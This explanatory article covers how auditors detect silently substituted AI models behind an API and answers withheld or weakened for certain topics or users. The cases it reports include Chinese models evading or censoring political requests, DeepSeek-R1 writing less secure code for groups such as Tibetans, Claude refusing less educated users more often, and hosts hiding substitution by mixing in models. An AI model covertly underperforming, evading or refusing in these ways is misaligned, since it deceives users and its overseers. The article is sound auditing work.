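*Silent model substitution* means serving a different or altered AI model under the same name without notice. It is easier to study than lost reach in one respect, because anyone can send an AI model the same question 200 times, whereas a post can't be shown to the same audience twice. Auditors can therefore measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

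Suppose Mara's tenants' group runs a chatbot that answers questions about rent law. The chatbot uses a Llama model, which the group pays a hosting company to access through an API. Meta, Llama's developer, has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many companies can therefore offer the same model, and the group has to trust that its host is really running it.

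### Why one name can cover several models

The host might have replaced the model with an updated version or changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model before a user's question. It might have compressed the model by *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer digits. This saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run, but slightly changes its answers. The host might also send some requests to a smaller model, either to save money or because the one Mara's group pays for is busy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that such rerouting may be well meant but can still invalidate research that relies on a particular model.

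Faults and unauthorised changes can have similar effects. In three incidents in 2025, Grok gave users on X answers shaped by an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A provider may not regard every change to a model as substitution. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes swapping one model for another from drift within one named version, which the provider considers the same model throughout. As with Twitter's denials of shadow banning, a company could truthfully deny having switched models after changing how a model runs.

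### What a user can see

Every user sees the text and how long it took to arrive. Suddenly faster responses might mean a smaller model is answering, but they might also mean fewer people are using the service. A change in response time is therefore a reason to test the model, but weak evidence on its own.

Some services also reveal the probabilities a model calculates as it writes. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, an endpoint is one model as offered by one host. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the working endpoints returned the highest of these probabilities on request. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI offered the top 20 in March 2025 and Anthropic offered none.

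Asking the model what it is does not help much. When Cai and colleagues asked, models named at most their family and developer, and rarely gave their size correctly. They usually claimed to be Llama if a system prompt told them to.

Comparing single answers also fails. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copy of the same model, using settings that should always select the most likely token. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from their own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Auditors therefore have to compare sets of answers.

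### A two-sample test, step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Mara's group could use it as follows:

1. Fix the prompts and settings. Gao and colleagues used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They set the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to 1, so that the model picks each token with the probability it has calculated.
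2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the host, or 250 from each.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
5. Shuffle the labels "trusted" and "host" among the 500 answers many times, and recalculate the distance each time.

The distance is an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

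D = M(trusted, trusted) + M(host, host) − 2 × M(trusted, host),

where M is the average number of matching positions in a pair of answers. Suppose two trusted answers match in 12 positions on average, two answers from the host in 14, and one of each in 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the host ran the same model, answers would be about as alike across the two sets as within them, and D would be close to 0. If only four of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

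Gao and colleagues mostly measured the noise floor directly instead of shuffling. They repeatedly drew both sets from the trusted model, which requires more samples.

Each answer can count as an independent observation here because the model generates it afresh. The answers are not independent if the host stores and reuses them. The result also applies only to the prompts tested, so a host could pass a test that uses Wikipedia passages and still serve altered answers about rent law.

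In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text. Power varied greatly between models. The test always detected Llama 3.1 8B when its weights were compressed to 4 bits each, but only 8% of the time at 8 bits, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

### Differences at 11 of 31 services

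In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at two common levels of precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test measures only how far apart the answers are. Compression, a watermark or wrongly applied settings could also cause a failure, so the result does not show that 11 hosts swapped the model.

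Passing does not prove that a model is unaltered either. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed at the time that it used quantisation. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest. The paper also says that the results were not shared with any of the tested companies before publication.

The trusted copy can be a developer's own service instead of a set of published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers of well-known models with the developers' services. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed from OpenAI's on two sets of test questions.

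### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

An audit that costs a dollar is cheap once but expensive every hour. Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by using token probabilities. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities for the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so they average them over several requests and compare two periods:

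S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. Retraining or compression usually alters most of a model's weights, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal it. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a model after a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At the usual 5% threshold, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each unchanged endpoint. They therefore reported a change only if S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights.

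None of the hosts contacted confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial, because the tokens' spelling changed but their probabilities did not.

A one-token check cannot detect a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers end sooner. The check also becomes impossible if the host requires longer outputs, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025, when it began requiring at least 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

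In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without using token probabilities. They set the temperature to 0, so that the model should always choose the most likely token, and look for prompts at which two tokens are almost tied, which they call *border inputs*. Tiny variations in the computation change which token is chosen, so the model sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. After even a small change to the weights, the model usually begins with the same token every time.

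A check sends five border inputs three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times for a quarter of the inputs. This will happen for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks (0.25^5), so that result is good evidence of a change.

Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who read the changelog would have known about the switch, so it was only partly silent.

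The method also does not work on every endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs at only 78% of the endpoints they searched, and at two others they could not see the first token because the host hid the model's reasoning.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text and a reference sample | Under $1 per audit |
| "x" with token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
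| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The annual costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. Hourly checks with a version of the test by Gao and colleagues would cost $67 a year and be slightly less accurate than checks with border inputs.

### When only some requests go to another model

A host can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, and the two-sample test did no better than chance.

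Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this situation. They run each answer from the host through a trusted copy of the model and measure how surprising the copy finds it:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

Here s_t is the surprise at token t, which is higher for less probable tokens. H_t is the expected surprise at that token, and σ_t² is the variance of the surprise. An answer with a z of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own answers are on average.

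Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together, whereas a substitute model adds a few very surprising answers. The researchers therefore find the temperature at which the host's scores balance out around zero, then count the answers with a z above 3. They set the alarm threshold by running the trusted model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold was five to eight such answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request, and exceeding it triggered an alarm.

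The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% across 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected the 10% mixture under the same conditions, although the Gao test had only two answers per prompt in this comparison.

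When the answers were long, the test almost always missed one plausible substitute, the previous release of the same model served by its own developer. It also raised alarms in 79% to 99% of audits of a host that openly adds its own system prompt. An alarm therefore means the answers are unusual for the model, and the auditor still has to find out why.

This test needs the model's weights, and so does the rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). *DiFR* (2025) can identify 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but only if the auditor has the weights and uses the host's random seed (the number that fixes its random choices). Mara's group could run any of the three tests if the host shared its seed where needed. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic could not, because neither company publishes the weights of its main commercial models.

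### Did GPT-4 get worse?

A real difference between two sets of answers is easy to misread as a decline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

The change was much larger than the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also found that the same version gave a different answer when asked again at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

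The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had shown a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. In the first version of the paper, every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "not prime" would score 0% on such a test, 100% on a test without primes and 50% on an even mixture, although its ability is the same in all three. They also pointed out that the June version of the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The study counted this output as code that would not run and did not check whether the code itself was correct.

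Chen and colleagues later made the test fairer by adding numbers that were not prime, and the figures of 84% and 51% come from that revised test. Anyone using the same prompt would therefore have seen a real decline on this task. But Chen's team attributes part of the decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable overall, though they are good evidence that updates can break software built around a particular prompt.

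This was not a silent substitution either, because OpenAI offered the two versions under different dates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a closer example, a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

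### Faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic then found three separate faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises them: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem resolved on 17 September.

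Some users suspected that Anthropic was reducing model quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this in a statement that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, writing that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its account is detailed and fits the intermittent symptoms, but outsiders cannot check it against the company's records. A two-sample test could have confirmed that the answers had changed, but not whether the cause was a fault or a cost-saving measure.

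An intermittent fault is also easy to miss. If 16% of requests are affected at random, someone who sends three has a 59% chance (0.84^3) of seeing nothing wrong. Users can then disagree about whether there is a problem even though they all report accurately.

In 2026, users reported a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

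- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions began to clear it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A later test found a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

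Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the tool, so it was not silent. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it credits users who posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find them.

None of the three changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested Claude through it every hour would have found nothing, even though Claude Code users were right that something had changed. Auditors therefore have to test the product people are complaining about.

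### ChatGPT's hidden switches

OpenAI's model switching in September 2025 was deliberate. In August, Fortune (2025) had reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models, with a router that chose between them. On 27 September, users reported that ChatGPT was also moving some conversations from the model they had selected to another one. One user, lex-au, investigated and reported in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that technical data sent to users' browsers named an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety".

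A day later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". He said that ChatGPT might switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, and that it would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had announced such routing for "acute distress" earlier that month, but The Decoder points out that Turley's description covered far more conversations. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, paying users could not turn the routing off, and it was not clear when a switch occurred.

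The users were right about the switches, and OpenAI's stated reason is plausible because the trigger was emotional content. But a test with Wikipedia passages or the letter "x" would have missed the switches. To detect such routing, auditors need prompts that should trigger it and similar prompts that should not. They use the same method to look for answers that differ by topic or user.

### Working without a trusted copy

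For a closed model, Gao and colleagues suggest using an earlier sample from the same service as the reference. Auditors should save the prompts, settings, complete answers and times from the first day. Sampling several times in the first week would show how much the answers vary between quiet and busy hours. At every later check, auditors can send the same prompts to an open model on their own computer as a negative control. If its answers also seem to change, the fault is probably in the auditors' software.

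This method detects a change but cannot show that the first sample came from the advertised model. If the host compressed the model before that sample, every later comparison could pass.

Comparing several hosts of the same model can expose one that differs from the rest. The majority may still be wrong, because hosts can make the same change at about the same time. The border-input study detected changes in two hosts' versions of a DeepSeek model in January 2026, and Together AI's changelog records that the company redirected the same model to a newer version that month.

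When auditors use an AI model to grade answers, the grader can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because those answers stay the same, a shift in the AI grader's scores for them means the grader has changed.

With a provider's cooperation, auditors could check the model more directly. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights it contains. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and have a way to verify the certified weights. A certificate for the model server would not have revealed the 2026 changes to Claude Code, because they were made in the tool, not the model.

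## Detecting AI answers withheld or weakened for particular topics or users

An AI provider can restrict a model's answers on certain subjects or for certain kinds of users and leave its other answers unchanged. Neutral prompts can reveal a substituted model but would usually miss these restrictions, so auditors have to vary the subject or the user and compare the answers.

### Refusals, evasions and worse answers

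Suppose Mara asks her tenants' group's chatbot how to challenge a rent increase by Harbour Homes, a large landlord. The chatbot might openly refuse, explain the appeal but omit the deadline, offer only general remarks about good relations with landlords, or draft a letter that cites the wrong law. Mara would notice a refusal, but the other three responses look like normal answers, and she could miss the deadline without suspecting that the chatbot had withheld anything.

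In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and separately measured refusals, the length of answers and the share that were completely inaccurate. One answer from a Chinese model covered internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. A model with little information about Liu could have made the same error without any censorship, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of suppression than a refusal.

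### Prompts that differ in one detail

Mara's group can test whether the landlord's name matters with a paired-prompt experiment:

1. Write pairs of questions that are identical except for the suspected trigger. One version names Harbour Homes, and the other names a landlord of similar size. To test for different treatment of users, the group would change the user's description instead.
2. Send every question in a new conversation and in random order, so that earlier messages, busy hours and updates do not favour either version.
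3. Repeat each question, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.
4. Replace the landlord's name in the answers with a blank. Graders who don't know which version they are reading then check each answer against a fixed list, such as the deadline, the tribunal and the evidence a tenant needs.

Suppose 30 of 200 answers about Harbour Homes are incomplete, compared with 10 of 200 about the other landlord. The rates are 15% and 5%, and the standard error of the difference is

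√[(0.15 × 0.85)/200 + (0.05 × 0.95)/200] = 0.030.

The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 experiments.

That calculation treats the 200 questions as independent. But perhaps the group wrote only ten templates and made 20 versions of each by changing the street and the rent. The design effect then matters again, and the same totals can mean very different things:

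- **The gap appears in every template.** Each template produces three incomplete answers about Harbour Homes and one about the other landlord. If the name made no difference, all ten templates would lean the same way only 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5^10).
- **Two templates produce the whole gap.** Each of the two has 15 incomplete answers about Harbour Homes and five about the other landlord, while the other eight templates have none. Two templates would lean the same way by chance half the time.

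In the second case, the chatbot may really respond differently to the name in those two questions. But that is weak evidence about how it treats Harbour Homes in general, and the group would learn more from writing new templates than from resending the old ones.

### Political requests about China and elsewhere

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest published experiment of this kind, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organising a petition, on 18 topics. The prompts in each set differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models openly refused English-language requests.

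| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The design rules out several other explanations. General caution or a difficult task would affect all three settings, and a reaction to place names would also affect the fictional setting. The prompts were in English, so translation played no part. The gap is 62 points with a standard error of 3, which accounts for prompts on the same topic being related, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

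The one remaining explanation that does not involve censorship is that a model might refuse in order to protect the user, because organising a petition in Beijing can be dangerous. This could explain the smaller gap in the US models, but it does not easily explain why the gap in the Chinese models was nearly three times as large.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. The difference was just as large when the activity supported the government, which resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found by posting on Chinese social media. The models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Difficulty recognising such requests does not explain these refusals, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify them, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled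 95% as not organising anyone.

Comparing whole models gives weaker evidence. On harmful requests, the gap in refusals between Chinese and US models was 18 points larger for political subjects than for others. But the comparison covered only eight models, and randomly relabelling them as Chinese or American produced a difference that large 24% of the time.

### Training data, language and safety rules

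Pan and Xu found larger differences between models. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions (DeepSeek refused about 36%), while no other model refused more than 2.8%. Chinese prompts produced more refusals, but language mattered much less than where the developer was based, which suggests that Chinese training data was not the main cause. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain it. However, Pan and Xu selected those 30 questions themselves, and their design cannot isolate the cause of the refusals. They caution that the study does not prove regulation was responsible.

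Training data may still affect answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the answers of GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to the Chinese government when researchers used Chinese instead of English. Both models come from American companies, so a pro-government answer in Chinese does not by itself show that a developer censored its model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference in the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

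Language also changes how models withhold answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the share of the Chinese models' political answers that avoided the request without refusing it rose from 2% in English to 23%. Some of these answers directed the user to official channels, for example. Auditors who counted only refusals would have missed most of this evasion.

General safety rules can also produce false findings. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so refusing them would not show political censorship. The researchers therefore built a new collection, dropped every prompt that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe, and kept 10,030 that DeepSeek-R1 censored.

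Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 had censored in English, so that collection can't provide a censorship rate. To measure one, they wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 of those categories. The original prompts had a 100% censorship rate in English because of how they were selected. R1 censored 81% of them when they were translated into Korean and 61% in Farsi. Some of the drop could come from that selection, and some from meaning lost in translation.

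### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. If the reasoning covers a subject that the answer leaves out, the model had the information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such omissions by asking R1, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

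Twelve topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, the answer contained none of the topic's keywords, though the reasoning contained at least one. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui, showed either problem.

The comparison has weaknesses. An answer can discuss "the incident" without repeating its name, and any good answer leaves out some of the reasoning. The sensitive prompts also mentioned China while the comparison prompts did not, so the two sets differed in more than sensitivity. Still, the sensitive answers kept significantly fewer keywords from the reasoning than the comparison answers did, which suggests that ordinary shortening does not fully explain the omissions.

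Qiu and colleagues found few blocked replies, whereas *R1dacted*, by Naseh and colleagues, reported high rates of censorship. *R1dacted* measured those rates in the full R1, not, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, in smaller models trained on R1's output, where it found censorship in at most 0.3% of answers. The teams probably counted different things. In 97% of the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China, which Qiu and colleagues would not have counted as blocked. An audit that relies on visible reasoning can also miss these replies, because there is no reasoning to compare with the answer.

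### Comparing a hosted service with its open weights

If the developer has published the model's weights, auditors can learn where a restriction operates by sending the same prompts to the hosted service and to a copy on their own computers.

| Hosted service | Auditors' copy | Likely location of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Answers | A filter, a system prompt or a different model at the host |
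| Withholds | Withholds | The weights, possibly with a filter as well |
| Answers | Withholds | The published weights, which the host may have altered |
| Answers | Answers | None found |

The two copies need the same settings, or a difference could come from the set-up. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 on rented servers, it first reproduced a benchmark score that DeepSeek had published, to rule out set-up errors.

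DeepSeek-R1 has restrictions both in its official app and in the model itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the app that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. R1 still censored answers when people ran it on their own computers, without the app's filters. CAISI ran its own copy of the later DeepSeek V3.1 and found a weaker pattern. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models.

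A model with the same weights can answer or refuse a question depending on how users access it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes 20 financial questions that Kimi K2.6 refused as "high risk" on its developer's own API but answered through another company's proxy. The name of a Chinese political leader in the attached documents usually triggered the refusals. This result points to a filter on the developer's API and is hard to explain by training data or difficult questions.

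Finding a restriction in the weights does not show that anyone intended it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the model they trained censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. A developer could include so few examples on purpose or copy them by accident along with another model's output. Auditors can't make this comparison for models with unpublished weights.

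### Less secure code for sensitive groups

Withholding is hardest to notice when the user gets a complete but worse product. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for this in computer code in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave DeepSeek-R1 and other models the same 50 programming tasks, with system prompts that described the customer in 121 ways, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model.

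In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the customer wasn't described, compared with 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike deliberately used the published weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app or API cannot be the cause.

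Chance is harder to rule out for this one figure. Each description produced 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250, and all the answers are independent, the p-value is about 0.03. Among 120 descriptions with no real effect, about two would show a rise at least this large. The comparison also changed two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet, and the published report gives no figure for a control system based elsewhere. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, which is better evidence because random variation would be unlikely to affect three related subjects in this way.

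Another AI model graded the code. Its verdicts on which code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers, but CrowdStrike's description of its method does not mention hiding the customer from the grader. If the grader could see the word "Tibet" in the code, it might have rated the same flaw more harshly.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests instead that political training taught R1 to associate these groups with something negative, and that this association affected unrelated work. This explanation is plausible but untested, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

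The refusals are easier to interpret. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, often with pieces of code, so lack of ability can't explain these refusals.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, placing a short biography of the user before each one. They kept the questions the same and varied the education, command of English and country of origin given in the biography.

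Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the user's biography described a less educated, non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models did not refuse these users more often, but all three gave less accurate answers to less educated users on a test of common misconceptions.

The researchers suggest that the difference arose because training had discouraged Claude from answering people it might misinform. Question difficulty cannot explain the difference, because every user asked the same questions. A safety rule that applies equally to everyone cannot explain it either, since Claude answered some questions about subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy for other users.

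Claude may also have been role-playing the person in the biography instead of answering them, since some of its replies were in broken English. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies may be caricatures. They also used few biographies compared with the number of questions, so the results are more reliable for these descriptions than for less educated people in general.

No direct replication on current models seems to exist. MIT News' *Study* covers a conference presentation of the same paper in 2026, not a new test. Three newer studies ask related questions:

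- Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, changed how well the request was written instead of describing the user. They tested 34 models on 190,911 versions of real writing requests, and the least fluent prompts received noticeably worse answers. This supports the concern about non-native speakers, though a model may simply be imitating the style of the prompt.
- *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that all four models it tested gave more complex explanations to students with a higher stated income. Race, caste and gender mostly made no significant difference after correction for multiple tests. A simpler explanation can be a better one, so this is different treatment but not necessarily worse treatment.
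- *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varied age, gender and nationality in requests for career advice. Neither model refused anyone, but their tone and hedging differed between groups.

Together they make it likely that current models still adapt to the user, but they do not show whether any current model refuses less educated users more often.

### What is easier and harder than on a platform

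Auditors of AI models have two large advantages over auditors of platforms. They can randomise the suspected trigger and repeat the test thousands of times at low cost, and they don't have to account for an audience's behaviour. Mara's videos may lose views because her followers have lost interest, but audience interest can't explain why a chatbot's answer omits a deadline.

Platforms often publish view counts, but there is no similar public figure for how many people received an incomplete answer. Auditors can ask volunteers for their saved conversations, but the volunteers will have asked different questions. Auditors also have to judge whether each answer is complete, which is harder than reading a view count.

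A clean test account may not represent real users either. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that stored memories could make ChatGPT and Gemini write vulnerable code for prompts that had previously produced safe code. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw services shut down whole conversations, which their main study could not measure because it tested single answers through APIs. As with platforms, a provider that recognises auditors can treat them differently.

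The hardest problem is a rare trigger. If a model withholds a proportion p of its answers, the probability of seeing no case in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 tests find no suppression, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Auditors would need 30,000 such tests to lower that limit to one in 10,000. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* found no refusals, but it used 30 prompts per group and model, so the refusal rate in any one group could still be up to about 10%. Qiu and colleagues found no omissions on 20 comparison topics, so the rate on such topics could still be as high as about 15%, which is above the 11% they found on sensitive topics.

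Real restrictions can be far rarer than that. In the financial benchmark, Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 questions. Someone who sent 300 of those questions, chosen at random, would have had about an 80% chance of seeing no refusal.

The limit of 3/n also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Auditors who repeat one question 300 times learn almost nothing about other questions. Suppose a chatbot weakens its answers only when a user names one organisation out of 50,000. Auditors who try 300 names at random have a 0.6% chance of including the right one. If users have already complained about answers involving that organisation, auditors can test its name first, and a few dozen well-matched pairs of prompts may be enough to detect a large effect.
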